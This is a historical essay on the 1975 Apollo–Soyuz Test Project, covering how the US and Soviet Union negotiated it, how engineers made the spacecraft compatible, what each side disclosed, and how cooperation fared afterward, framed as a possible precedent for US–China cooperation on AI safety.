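# The Apollo–Soyuz Test Project as a precedent for US–China cooperation on AI safety

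## What was Apollo–Soyuz, and how did two rivals agree to it?

The Apollo–Soyuz Test Project, flown by the United States and the Soviet Union in July 1975, was the first crewed space mission that two countries carried out together. A Soyuz spacecraft carrying the cosmonauts Alexei Leonov and Valery Kubasov lifted off from Baikonur, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 15 July. An Apollo carrying Thomas Stafford, Vance Brand and Deke Slayton followed from Florida seven and a half hours later. The two craft docked on 17 July and stayed joined for about 44 hours while the crews visited each other. On 19 July the craft separated, docked again and then separated for the last time. Soyuz landed on 21 July, and Apollo, the last to fly, came down near Hawaii on 24 July. NASA, the American space agency, says the purpose was to test compatible docking systems and the possibility of international rescue in space.

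The flight took place in the middle of détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension that lasted from about 1969 to 1979 and brought summits and arms control agreements. It has since become a stock example of rivals doing limited technical work together, and people now apply it to China. Clayton Swope (2025), in *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to offer Beijing a joint project on astronaut safety. A few writers extend the comparison to artificial intelligence. How well it applies there depends partly on why the United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree in the early 1970s after failing to throughout the 1960s.

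### Why the offers of the 1960s failed

On 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to back a Moon landing by the end of the decade. Within two weeks, he was in Vienna suggesting to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries go together. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament would have to come first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025). Kennedy repeated the offer publicly at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, but again nothing came of it.

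Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer in the Soviet rocket industry, explained the refusal decades later in PBS's *Interview with Dr. Sergei N. Khrushchev*. He said his father turned down a joint programme in Vienna because it would let the Americans find out how weak the Soviet Union was, which might tempt them to start a war. Space rockets and missiles were then largely the same machines. The R-7, which put the first satellite into orbit, began as an intercontinental missile. Its launch sites cost half a billion roubles each, which led Khrushchev to cancel all but four, so he was mostly hiding a shortage of missiles.

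By the autumn of 1963, according to Sergei, his father had changed his mind about a joint Moon mission. Sharing a programme would be cheaper, and he had come to trust Kennedy more after the Cuban missile crisis. Sergei told the journalist Frank Sietzen (1997), in *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer*, that his father also thought the Americans would get Soviet technology anyway if they wanted it, and that the Soviets might gain more from the exchange than they gave away. Kennedy died that November, and Khrushchev lost office the following October. This account rests on the word of one witness, Khrushchev's son. Sietzen also gives a good reason to doubt American support, since Congress had been voting money to beat the Russians to the Moon and might well have refused to pay for a joint mission.

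The two countries did cooperate on smaller projects. After John Glenn's orbital flight in February 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters, and Hugh Dryden of NASA began talks with Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Their agreement led to modest work on weather satellites and the Earth's magnetic field, and to joint tests with an American communications satellite in 1964.

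### From letters to a signed agreement

The fullest account of what happened next is NASA's official history, *The Partnership*, by Edward and Linda Ezell (1978). The Ezells had free access to the agency's papers and people, but the Soviets politely declined to discuss history with them, so the book gives essentially the American side.

Thomas Paine, who became head of NASA in March 1969, thought the agency could no longer rely on the Soviet threat for support and should "stop waving the Russian flag". That April, Ezell and Ezell write, he began sending letters to the Soviet Academy. He offered to carry Soviet instruments on American spacecraft and invited Blagonravov, who declined, to the launch of Apollo 11. He also proposed to the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, that the Soviets take part in the Viking mission to Mars. Keldysh turned that down in December, saying that instruments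 duplicating American measurements were hardly worth installing, but he agreed that cooperation had been too limited and asked for a few months to prepare a meeting.

The idea of a common docking system came from a committee that President Richard Nixon set up in late 1969 to study cooperation with the Soviets. All its members except the Defense Department's favoured doing more, and one suggestion was docking hardware that would let each country rescue the other's crews. Paine raised it with Blagonravov over dinner in New York on 24 April 1970. Paine had testified earlier that day about Apollo 13, whose oxygen tank had burst on the way to the Moon. Anatoly Zak (2025), in *Origin of the Apollo-Soyuz project*, credits that accident with turning attention back to international rescue. The accident surely helped, but the committee had already been at work for months.

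Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, pressed the same idea less tactfully in Moscow in May. He gave Keldysh and his colleagues press articles on what he called the "rather disgraceful history" of Soviet silence in the face of NASA's offers. Then he told them the plot of *Marooned*, a recent Hollywood film in which a cosmonaut brings oxygen to a stranded American. He recalled that they were shocked that an American film would have a Soviet hero. They liked the docking proposal but had to refer it to their superiors, and in July the Soviet Academy sent word through the Soviet embassy that it was ready to talk. Paine made the formal proposal on 31 July. On 4 September he specifically proposed that a Soyuz visit Skylab, the space station that NASA planned to launch in 1973. He did not expect the Soviets to accept, but he wanted to head off what he later called "prolonged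 general discussions in which everyone agreed to 'cooperate' but nothing actually happened".

Robert Gilruth, director of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, took a small team to Moscow that October. American diplomats and intelligence officers had warned them that the Soviets would talk and talk and in the end "break our hearts". According to Ezell and Ezell, the teams instead held two days of technical briefings, and then Konstantin Feoktistov, a spacecraft designer who had flown in space, produced a draft agreement. Glynn Lunney, one of the Americans, estimated that 98 per cent of it survived into the text they signed on 28 October. The two sides set up three joint working groups of engineers, each responsible for one technical area, and agreed to exchange requirements over the winter. These plans concerned future spacecraft, and apart from Paine's Skylab idea, nobody had yet proposed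 a specific mission.

Gilruth's engineers wanted a real mission to work on. Before proposing one in Moscow, George Low, who was running NASA after Paine's resignation, went to see Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, on 12 January 1971. "As long as you stick to space, do anything you want to do," Kissinger told him, according to Ezell and Ezell. He asked only that NASA people not encourage the idea that they could solve political problems because they could reach technical agreements. Relations were bad that month. A Soviet court had sentenced two Jewish would-be hijackers to death, militants in New York and Washington were bombing Soviet premises, and the Soviet ambassador had warned that his government could not guarantee the safety of Americans in Moscow. Low noticed no sign of this tension when he arrived. On 20 January he privately suggested to Keldysh and Feoktistov that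 they build the docking system for the existing Apollo and Soyuz craft.

Both men were intrigued, but neither could commit his government. According to Ezell and Ezell, the official reply in March was that the idea "requires further study". The Soviets then postponed the May meeting. The engineers met in Houston in June 1971 and concluded that a joint flight looked feasible. By then the Soviets had launched their first Salyut space station, and the favoured plan became an Apollo visit to a Salyut.

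That plan lasted until April 1972. Kissinger wanted a firm recommendation from NASA by the middle of the month, in time for Nixon's summit in Moscow, and Low flew there to find out whether the Soviets understood what a joint mission would involve. The White House wanted the trip kept quiet, so Low's secretary bought his tickets from an ordinary travel agent, but on the day he left, the *New York Times* ran a front-page interview in which a Soviet academician mentioned the coming talks. At the opening session, Vladimir Kotelnikov, standing in for Keldysh, who was sick, announced that the Soviets would not use Salyut. He said it had only one docking port and that adding another would take too much time and money. Zak notes that the two-port station the plan required existed only in drawings. Kotelnikov offered a Soyuz instead and insisted that everything else they had agreed on would stand.

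Low accepted almost at once. The change cut the number of launches from three to two, and the crews could still visit each other, which was the part the public would care about. The rest of the talks were harder. Passages that appeared settled in English seemed to mean something different when translated back from Russian, and Low told the Soviets that he would advise Nixon against the flight without firm principles on organisation and schedule. The two sides agreed on seventeen points, which Ezell and Ezell print in full. For instance, each country would control its own spacecraft, and each crew would learn enough of the other's language to act on what it heard. The points on crew training and the release of news about the flight were the hardest to negotiate.

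None of this bound either government. Just before the trip, Theodore Eliot (1972) had told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* that the trip's purpose was to give Nixon "a viable option for a joint announcement in May", and that a statement of principles would not commit the president in any way. The White House approved the talks on that understanding.

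Drafting of the treaty began only in the week before the summit. On 20 May the Soviets sent back a text much longer than the American one, and Low spent a Saturday at the State Department reworking it until the middle of the night. His one large change was to cut a section on communications satellites, because they were a commercial business in the United States and NASA could not negotiate for it. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the finished text, the *Agreement of cooperation* (1972), in Moscow on 24 May. It ran for five years, so it was due for renewal in 1977. The two governments agreed to cooperate in fields such as space meteorology, the study of the natural environment and space medicine. They also agreed to develop compatible docking systems "in order to enhance the safety of manned flight", and to test them in 1975 by docking an Apollo with a Soyuz and having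 the crews exchange visits.

### What each side wanted

The stated aim was rescue, which gave both governments a purpose that was hard to object to but was not very practical in the near term. In August 1970, NASA planner Leroy Roberts found that a Soyuz could hardly take in three Americans and that the two craft normally flew in different orbits. An Apollo could in principle help a Soyuz, but only if NASA kept a rocket and a spacecraft standing by for Soviet flights. Ezell and Ezell report that he saw more use for a common docking system on future space stations. Before the first Moscow trip, Arnold Frutkin, NASA's head of international affairs, told reporters not to make too much of rescue; the Soviets had simply picked docking from a long list of American offers.

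NASA also needed a mission to fly. The Moon landings were ending, and budget cuts in 1972 stopped plans for the large space station meant to follow Skylab. A *Wall Street Journal* headline from the week before the summit, which Ezell and Ezell list in their notes, described the bargain as "Soviets Need the Technology, NASA Needs the Money". The White House wanted a visible result to announce in Moscow.

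The Soviet motives are harder to document. Money had been a consideration for Khrushchev in 1963, and Keldysh complained to Gilruth in 1970 about having to keep justifying the space programme to budget planners. Parity probably mattered more. The Soviets had just lost the race to the Moon, and a flight in which each country supplied one spacecraft would present them as the Americans' equals. Some American critics objected to it for that reason, but the Houston engineers had called in their guidelines for a mission in which both countries could show "equal skill and effort". American pride also played a part. Dropping Salyut appealed to Low partly because the flight would no longer remind people that the Soviets had a space station and NASA did not.

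### Was the mission a product of détente?

Swope says the flight was the culmination of nearly two decades of work by officials and scientists who believed in peaceful cooperation, and that it happened during détente but not because of it. This matters to his argument about China because, if Apollo–Soyuz did not depend on a thaw in relations, a similar project today might not either. NASA's *50 Years Ago* takes the more usual view and places the start of the docking talks "in the climate of détente".

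There is a fair amount of evidence for Swope's view. In his foreword to the Ezells' book, Christopher Kraft, who ran the Houston centre at the time of the flight, called the project the product of "nearly 20 years" of evolution. Some of the same people were also involved over the years. Blagonravov, Dryden's counterpart in 1962, was Paine's dinner guest in 1970. Frutkin went with Dryden to the first talks in New York and was still taking part in talks in Moscow ten years later. Even the three working groups followed a model from the 1962 agreement.

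But those two decades produced mostly refusals. Cross (2022), in *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, writes that in the 1960s the effort to cooperate "was often stronger than actual cooperation". Frutkin, who had been through those years, found the October 1970 meeting "clearly different from anything we had ever had before with them". Steady effort cannot by itself explain a sudden change in results. Several things had changed at about the same time: the Moon race was over, both countries had working spacecraft, and relations were beginning to improve. Kraft thought the hardware alone would have made an earlier joint flight very difficult. Because these changes came together, nobody can say with much confidence how much each one mattered.

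Technical talks began nineteen months before the May 1972 summit and continued through January 1971, when relations were bad, so the engineers did not need consistently warm relations. They did need permission. Nixon had encouraged Paine's approaches in July 1969 and publicly endorsed talks a year later, while his government was already negotiating with Moscow over strategic arms. But the engineers had permission only to talk until the summit, when the two leaders committed their countries to a flight. The long effort that Swope describes explains why a workable plan existed by then, but not why the leaders signed an agreement. He partly concedes this when he calls the decision to cooperate political as well as practical. No one knows whether the working groups would have got their flight without a summit to aim for.

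## How did the engineers make the spacecraft compatible, and what did each side reveal?

The agreement gave the engineers a little over three years to join two spacecraft that nobody had designed to meet. They kept the job manageable by working on the interface, the parts of the two craft that had to match, and leaving the rest of each craft to the country that built it. NASA's public leaflet *Apollo Soyuz Test Project* (1975) describes each country as "separately developing" its own docking system. *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* (2021), by the historian Andrew Jenks, reports that the Soviet engineers grew so fond of the English word "interface" that they began to see interfaces everywhere. The mission appeals as a precedent largely because this approach suggests that rivals can cooperate without telling each other much, though in practice the Americans needed to know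 a good deal about Soyuz beyond its docking ring.

### Two directors and five working groups

The technical directors were Glynn Lunney for the Americans, who had been at the first Moscow talks in 1970, and Konstantin Bushuyev for the Soviets. Ezell and Ezell write that in July 1972 the two men raised the number of joint working groups from three to five, which covered mission planning, guidance and control, the docking mechanism, communications and tracking, and life support. Each group had an American and a Soviet chairman. The groups met in Houston or Moscow and signed minutes of what they had agreed, and then each side did its work at home.

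Messages moved slowly at first. In early 1971, a letter between Houston and the Soviet Academy took almost a month to get a reply. By 1974, Lunney and Bushuyev were talking on regular telephone calls, although Ezell and Ezell note that Bushuyev generally lacked the authority to make decisions. In the spring of 1972, before the summit had committed either government to a flight, Bill Creasy of NASA and Yevgeny Bobrov worked together at a drafting table on the first Soviet–American engineering drawings, four sheets that helped fix the dimensions of the docking system.

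The crews trained in both countries from 1973, and in April 1975 the Americans saw the launch site at Baikonur. In flight, each man spoke the other crew's language. Jenks explains that this put the burden on the native listener, who was better placed to work out what a halting speaker meant. This worked even though the crews were not fluent.

The two sides mostly kept politics out of their meetings. George Low of NASA led a delegation to Moscow for a review in October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war and a quarrel between the two countries' academies over the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. Ezell and Ezell quote Low as saying that neither subject came up during the visit.

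### Docking without a passive partner

Before the project, each country had docked only its own spacecraft in orbit. Apollo carried a probe that slid into a cone, called a drogue, on the craft it was meeting. Soyuz used the same principle with different parts. Both systems needed a probe on one craft and a cone on the other, so two craft with probes could not dock. Caldwell Johnson, who led NASA's docking design, also complained that the hardware blocked the tunnel between the craft, filling "the very passageway that you want to open".

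The simplest solution was to fit an Apollo drogue inside the Soyuz cone, and Ezell and Ezell say Low had this in mind when he went to Moscow in January 1971. Johnson had proposed something similar there in October 1970. According to Jenks, the Soviets did not intend to be the passive partner. Johnson used to joke that neither country wanted to play the female role in front of the whole world.

The engineers settled on an androgynous system, APAS-75, in which both craft carry the same kind of mechanism. Its parts sit around the rim and leave the middle clear for the crew. Two identical rings can lock together if each has hooks on one side of an axis and catches in the matching places on the other, because every hook then meets a catch when the rings face each other.

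Before contact, the active craft extends its guide ring, which in the Soviet version stands on six movable rods, and the passive craft keeps its own ring pulled back. Each ring has three petals that slide between the other's petals and align the rings. Latches on the active ring then snap onto the passive craft, and the rods absorb the remaining motion. Once the ring has straightened, it retracts and draws the two craft together. A circle of stronger hooks then closes and squeezes the seals until the joint is airtight. *Androgynous Peripheral Docking System*, a technical description of the Soviet mechanism, describes a control panel with lights for capture, ring alignment, interface alignment and sealing, so the crew could follow each step.

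The origin of the androgynous design is disputed. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the lead Soviet docking engineer, wrote in his memoirs that his team had designed androgynous rings between 1968 and 1970. In Ezell and Ezell's account, he began in October 1970 with a variation on NASA's idea. Jenks concludes that the two sides probably reached the idea at about the same time, which seems fair because each account favors the side telling it. NASA's model had four petals, and Syromyatnikov wanted three. Johnson agreed to three, which surprised the Soviets, who had expected a fight. Some of his colleagues in Houston accused him of giving in. The Soviets adopted the American design for the latches.

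Each country then built its own version to the shared dimensions, the American one with hydraulic shock absorbers and the Soviet one with electromechanical ones. A special model of Soyuz carried the Soviet half, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The docking group signed a plan to test a two-fifths-scale model in Moscow in December 1972, spent fourteen weeks on development tests in 1973, and ran qualification tests in Houston in the summer of 1974. Ezell and Ezell report that the alignment pins and sockets still did not fit properly after these tests, and Lunney called for changes.

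### Two kinds of air

Apollo's cabin held nearly pure oxygen at 258 millimetres of mercury, or about 5 pounds per square inch (psi). Soyuz held ordinary air at sea-level pressure, 760 millimetres or 14.7 psi. People breathing ordinary air have nitrogen dissolved in their bodies, and if the pressure around them falls too fast, the nitrogen forms bubbles and causes the bends.

One way to gauge the risk is to divide the nitrogen pressure before the move by the total pressure after it. Air is roughly 79 per cent nitrogen, counting a little argon, so the nitrogen pressure in a normal Soyuz cabin was about 11.6 psi. Moving straight into Apollo would give a ratio of 11.6 to 5, or 2.3. To do that safely, a crew member would first have to breathe pure oxygen for a long time to flush the nitrogen from his body. If he did so inside Soyuz, the oxygen he breathed out would enrich the cabin air and make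 a fire more likely. NASA's life-support engineers worried most about fire. In 1967, a fire in pure oxygen had killed the crew of Apollo 1 on the launch pad.

Neither spacecraft could adopt the other's cabin atmosphere. Ezell and Ezell write that by October 1972 the engineers had established that Apollo could not operate above a cabin pressure of 325 millimetres of mercury, and that Soyuz could have no more than 40 per cent oxygen because of the risk of fire.

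The engineers made the spacecraft compatible partly by using a docking module, a small airlock that NASA built and Apollo carried into orbit. It was the mission's only wholly new piece of spacecraft. Apollo and Soyuz were much like the craft that had flown before, according to NASA's *Apollo Soyuz, mission evaluation report*. The module let astronauts move between the two cabins without changing the pressure in either. On their way to Soyuz, they entered the module, shut the Apollo hatch behind them, raised the pressure to match the Soviet cabin, and opened the far hatch. On the way back, they shut the Soyuz hatch and lowered the pressure to match Apollo's.

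With only the airlock, the crews would still have had the long wait on oxygen. At the October 1972 meeting, the Soviets offered to lower the pressure in Soyuz while the craft were docked, which Ezell and Ezell call an "important Soviet design concession". In December 1974, the Soyuz 16 crew rehearsed the Soviet half of the mission and lowered the cabin pressure to 540 millimetres of mercury, then to 510, or about 9.9 psi.

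The flight log does not list the nitrogen pressure, but the oxygen content sets limits on it. With the full 40 per cent oxygen, the nitrogen pressure would be 5.9 psi and the ratio 1.2. With the 21 per cent found in ordinary air, the ratio would be 1.6. The launch team had added some oxygen before lift-off, so the true ratio was probably between these two values, both of which are far below 2.3. A ratio of 1.4 would correspond to about 29 per cent oxygen.

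### What the Soviets disclosed

NASA could test a docking ring, but it could not judge whether its astronauts would be safe inside a Soyuz without knowing how Soyuz had failed, and at the start it knew very little. Ezell and Ezell note that NASA's early drawings of the Soviet docking gear assumed a hull 2.08 metres across, when the real one measured 2.2. The Americans did not understand until October 1972 that no Soyuz had ever carried pressurised gas to top up a leaking cabin. The Soviets agreed to add an emergency system.

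In June 1971, days after Soviet engineers had left the talks in Houston, a leak killed the crew of Soyuz 11, Georgi Dobrovolsky, Vladislav Volkov and Viktor Patsayev, on their way home from the first Salyut station. That July, the official commission said only that the craft had lost its seal and that its structure was sound. When Robert Gilruth, the head of the Houston centre, asked whether Apollo might have the same fault, he learned that a "specific and particular defect" was responsible, but not what it was. In a later chronology, NASA credits the Soviets with "unprecedented frankness" for telling it about the lost seal. This is an overstatement, since the public statement used the same words.

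Bushuyev gave the Americans a fuller explanation more than two years later, at the Moscow review of October 1973. The explosive bolts that separated the capsule from the rest of the craft had jolted open a valve. According to NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age*, Patsayev tried to shut it by hand and failed. The three men were not wearing pressure suits.

The Soviets answered faster after the next failure. Soyuz 15 failed to dock with the Salyut 3 station in August 1974 and came down at night after two days. The day after the launch, Bushuyev told Lunney by telephone that the flight was testing an automatic docking system that had no part in the joint mission. Ezell and Ezell quote the joint minutes from September, which confirm that some readings went out of range and the crew switched the system off. NASA got the facts it needed, but in a flattering version. The minutes say that the crew landed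 after completing the planned programme, while the Soviet general Vladimir Shatalov told reporters in Houston that the flight ended because the system was not working properly.

The Soviets also reported on the test flights of the modified Soyuz. Kosmos 638 and Kosmos 672 flew without crews in April and August 1974, and both succeeded. Soyuz 16 followed in December, carrying a ring that stood in for Apollo's half of the docking system. The two sides had agreed that NASA would track the flight as practice and get five days' notice of the launch. Then the Soviets added the condition that NASA keep the date from the press. NASA refused, and Lunney replied that he would rather not be told the date until he could make it public. A security guard in Houston took the first call from Moscow about three hours after lift-off.

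On 5 April 1975, three months before the joint flight, a Soyuz on its way to Salyut 4 failed to reach orbit. Bushuyev told Lunney three days later that the rocket was an older version and that the fault would not affect the mission, although he had not yet finished his analysis. NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, passed this on to President Gerald Ford the same day. In May, according to Ezell and Ezell, Bushuyev explained that a relay had failed, some of the latches holding the rocket's stages together had fired too early, and the stages had not fully separated. The escape sequence brought the two cosmonauts back to earth under nearly 14 times the force of gravity, and they landed in waist-deep snow. The rockets for the joint mission were a newer version, which had a different relay and circuit and had already flown ten times.

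The Americans had less to disclose, because so much about Apollo was already public. They still sent the Soviets the Apollo 13 accident report, and Bushuyev was surprised by how detailed the American safety assessments were.

The Soviets kept much of their space programme secret. NASA's official partner, the Academy of Sciences, did not build spacecraft. Jenks describes it as a front for an industry that belonged to the secret military complex. The Soviets built a separate test site for the project so that the Americans would not have to enter the usual ones. Six weeks before the flight, American senators were still asking the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) how much the Soviet space programme cost, how many military people worked in it, and how far Soyuz flights served intelligence purposes.

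### Was it safe, and was it a giveaway?

American critics said that Soyuz would endanger the astronauts and that the Soviets would take American technology. In January 1974 the magazine *Aviation Week*, relying on NASA's astronauts, reported that Soyuz was in some respects less capable than Mercury, the American capsule of the early 1960s. The astronauts liked to fly their own ships, and the complaint was mainly about control. The Soviets had built Soyuz to fly automatically under commands from the ground, and the cosmonauts mostly monitored its systems. Ezell and Ezell answer that the Soviet approach was different rather than worse. That is a reasonable defense of the design, but it does not explain the Soviet record of failures.

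Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who chaired the subcommittee that handled NASA's budget, pressed this point hardest. After Soyuz 15, he asked for a full safety review and objected to risking lives for the diplomatic benefits of détente. In February 1975, an advisory panel on aerospace safety told NASA that its confidence in the crew's safety was "essentially equal" to that for earlier orbital flights. According to Ezell and Ezell, the panel was reassured by the testing of the new equipment and by the automatic design that the astronauts disliked.

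Proxmire then turned to the CIA, whose deputy director for science and technology, Carl Duckett, briefed the subcommittee in secret on 4 June 1975. Proxmire had part of the testimony declassified and released it on 2 July. In it, Duckett doubted that the Soviets, who already had a crew aboard Salyut 4, could manage two missions at once. Proxmire wanted NASA to wait until that crew was home. Fletcher replied that the Soviets would run the flights from separate control centres with separate teams. NASA calculated that the two missions would be in contact with the same ground station only twice, for no more than a minute and a half each time. Ezell and Ezell print both sides of the exchange, in which Fletcher gave the more specific answer.

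On the eve of the launch, Proxmire issued another list drawn from CIA data. He said that the Soyuz docking system had failed almost half the time, that there had been "some technology flow" to the Soviet Union, and that more could leak through future joint missions. The *Washington Post* had just called the flight "Another Wheat Deal", a reference to a subsidised sale of American grain to the Soviets that many considered a giveaway.

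The declassified record of Duckett's briefing, the CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975), is milder. He told the senators that the Soviet gains were "fairly minimal", since much of the information about Apollo was public, and that the main gain was a look at more efficient American training methods. The record is a CIA lawyer's summary, not a transcript, and Duckett relied on NASA to protect classified technology. Still, Proxmire's own list names a view of American management and operations as the chief Soviet benefit, which is close to Duckett's assessment. Ezell and Ezell call the giveaway charge "unfounded" and estimate that about 100 Americans and at most 200 Soviets were in direct contact. Their verdict goes a little too far, because knowing how to run a complex programme has some value, but no evidence has emerged of a serious loss of hardware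 secrets.

Proxmire had better support for his claim that the United States had little to gain technically. Duckett agreed and considered the benefits political. A CIA analyst had already told congressional staff that "little or nothing" could be gained, according to the CIA's *Briefing to the House of Representatives Science and Astronautics Committee* (1973).

Safety knowledge could also have other uses. The CIA reported Soviet interest in buying American space suits after a meeting on space medicine, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *US Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space* (2021). Pressure suits might have saved the Soyuz 11 crew, but the CIA also noted that the Soviets would need a suit of the American type to land on the Moon.

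Jenks attributes the talk of a giveaway to a Cold War habit of assuming that any Soviet gain was an American loss. That habit helps explain the tone of the attacks, but the CIA's assessments are better evidence of what was actually transferred.

Soyuz performed well, and the flight's worst safety problems involved Apollo. During the second docking, Apollo's thrusters fired by mistake and jolted the joined craft. Jenks, drawing on Soviet memoirs, says the Americans denied this until they saw the telemetry, though Syromyatnikov thought the Soviet side shared some of the blame. During Apollo's descent, toxic nitrogen tetroxide fumes entered the cabin.

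## What did the cooperation produce, and how long did it last?

The flight produced a docking system that had worked in orbit, procedures for running one mission from two control centres, and a group of engineers who knew one another. *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts NASA's direct spending at $214.2 million. NASA also used a spacecraft and a rocket left over from the Moon programme, worth another $100 million, and may have charged some support costs to other budgets. Critics called the flight a "250 million dollar handshake", and people still usually cite about that figure. The Soviets did not publish what they spent.

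The scientific results were modest. The crews carried out five joint experiments. In one, Apollo backed away from Soyuz and blocked the Sun so that the cosmonauts could photograph the solar corona. Critics thought the money would have bought better science elsewhere, and science alone would hardly have justified the flight.

The rescue capability, which was the project's stated purpose, disappeared almost at once because the two countries no longer had a pair of spacecraft that could use the shared docking system. Apollo never flew again, and the ordinary Soyuz kept its older docking probe. Thomas Stafford, the Apollo commander, recalled in an interview for NASA that he had bet before liftoff that this would be the last crewed American launch for five years. The gap lasted nearly six, until the Space Shuttle flew in April 1981. Supporters pointed to other benefits. Thomas Paine, the former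 NASA head who had started the talks, wrote in 1984 that the project had led to "a more open" Soviet space programme.

### The second flight that never happened

NASA wanted a successor to Apollo–Soyuz and raised the idea in May 1975, two months before the launch, according to Joseph Whelan's 1982 study for the US Senate, *Soviet Space Cooperation*. The Soviets preferred to finish one project before committing to another. After talks in Washington in October 1976, NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed on 11 May 1977 to study docking the Shuttle with a Salyut space station. A week later, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko renewed the 1972 space agreement for another five years.

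The new plan made more technical sense than the first flight because a Salyut could stay in orbit for years, while the Shuttle could make repeated trips to bring it people and heavy supplies. The planners assumed a first flight in 1981 and also agreed to look into an international space platform. In Moscow in November 1977, the Soviets handed over eleven proposals for experiments. NASA was interested but careful. Noel Hinners, its head of space science, told Congress that the joint experiments would have to compete on merit with the agency's other missions, and that he wanted each country to contribute about half the resources.

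The next meeting, due in the United States in April 1978, never took place. The US government asked to postpone it while agencies reviewed the plan. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the White House had begun to doubt whether it wanted to be seen as Moscow's partner in another expensive spectacle while the two governments were quarrelling over human rights. Officials also worried about technology transfer. The office's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) reports that an official review found no technology losses from Apollo–Soyuz, although the Soviets had probably learned a good deal about how NASA managed large projects. The CIA had told senators much the same in 1975. The review still recommended keeping any further cooperation at arm's length.

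Whelan blames the downturn mainly on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which he calls a "watershed event", but his own chronology suggests that the joint flight was in trouble well before then. In February 1980, NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, told senators that the working groups had been idle for more than a year and a half, so they must have stopped by the summer of 1978. The invasion made it much harder to restart them. Alexei Leonov, who had commanded the Soyuz, explained the lack of progress by saying that the Shuttle was late and the 1977 agreement was "practically no longer being carried out".

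President Jimmy Carter cut most of the remaining cooperation after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In late 1981, after the Polish government imposed martial law, the Reagan administration announced that it would let the space agreement expire. The agreement expired in May 1982, ten years after Nixon and Kosygin signed the original.

In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment found "little evidence" that cooperation in space could substantially improve US–Soviet relations. Cooperation had usually followed good relations, and both countries kept building up their military space systems throughout the 1970s. The office also noted that people disagreed over whether relations would have been worse without cooperation, which nobody can test. But the United States chose to freeze cooperation, while France continued its long-running space programme with the Soviets despite the same events, because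 French officials valued the science and open contact with Moscow more than making a protest.

### What survived the freeze

The joint working groups ended after 1982, but some work continued, with the White House approving it case by case.

Biology was the most successful area of the cooperation. The Soviet satellite Kosmos 782 carried eleven American experiments in 1975, Kosmos 936 carried seven in 1977, and Kosmos 1129 carried fourteen in 1979. The agreement lapsed in 1982, but Kosmos 1514, which carried monkeys, flew with four more American experiments in 1983, and another American payload followed in 1985. American specialists took the experiments to Moscow in self-contained packages and explained how to look after them until launch. They could not visit the launch or recovery sites, but the Soviets were flexible in other ways and once let an overweight American experiment fly.

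The Soviets also shared medical data from their long flights, including scans of cosmonauts' bones. This was valuable because the United States had no crewed flights between 1975 and 1981. Scientists who met at the Office of Technology Assessment in May 1984 thought cooperation in the life sciences had gone well because the two sides had different strengths, well-defined questions and equipment that raised few worries about technology transfer. They also credited the trust built over years of working together.

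Other scientists worked with the Soviets through third countries. Three American instruments flew on the Soviet VEGA probes to Venus and Halley's Comet under German and Hungarian arrangements. In December 1984, one of the instruments' builders boasted publicly of having outmanoeuvred the Washington bureaucracy. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 report, the angry reviewing agencies then refused further approvals, including for an instrument meant for a Soviet mission to Mars.

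Cospas–Sarsat, a satellite system for finding ships and aircraft in distress, came closer than Apollo–Soyuz to delivering practical rescue. A passing satellite picks up the radio signal from an emergency beacon, and a ground station calculates the beacon's position from the shift in the signal's frequency as the satellite moves. The United States, Canada and France built one half of the system, Sarsat, and the Soviet merchant marine ministry was responsible for the other, Cospas. The partners signed a memorandum in 1979, separate from the space agreement. The first Soviet satellite went up in June 1982, a month after the space agreement lapsed, and the White House let the project continue because of its humanitarian value.

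By April 1985, the system had helped rescuers save about 374 people. When the only American satellite failed in June 1984, the service ran entirely on Soviet satellites until the United States launched a replacement that December. During those months, the partners signed a new memorandum to keep the service running through 1990.

The engineers made the interface even narrower than it had been for Apollo–Soyuz. Each half of the system could work without the other, but together they covered more of the world more often. The partners agreed on broadcast frequencies and passed alerts between their control centres, but exchanged no technology. The United States benefited more. It had beacons on more than 200,000 civil aircraft and 6,000 ships, while the Soviets did not yet routinely carry them, and none of the people rescued by then came from the Soviet bloc.

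These surviving projects are good evidence that small technical projects can outlast a political break, but weaker evidence that new ones can start during it. The partners set up Cospas–Sarsat in 1979, and the biologists planned the 1983 flight before the agreement expired. By 1984, Soviet officials were saying that even exchanges between individual scientists could not continue indefinitely without a new agreement between the governments.

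### From a new agreement to a shared station

In January 1984, the Reagan administration privately proposed a simulated rescue involving the Shuttle and the Salyut 7 station. The Soviets showed little interest, perhaps because the Americans would be the rescuers. Concerned about Reagan's planned missile defences, they insisted for the next two years that progress on space weapons come first. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped that condition in 1986, and the two governments signed a new agreement in April 1987.

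The agreement was cautious. It brought back the joint working groups but listed sixteen approved topics, and in crewed flight it allowed only medical research. In a 1995 report, the Office of Technology Assessment attributed these restrictions in large part to the experience of the 1970s. Even modest projects moved slowly. An American instrument for measuring ozone flew on a Soviet weather satellite in August 1991 after more than two years of negotiation, most of it among American agencies over technology controls.

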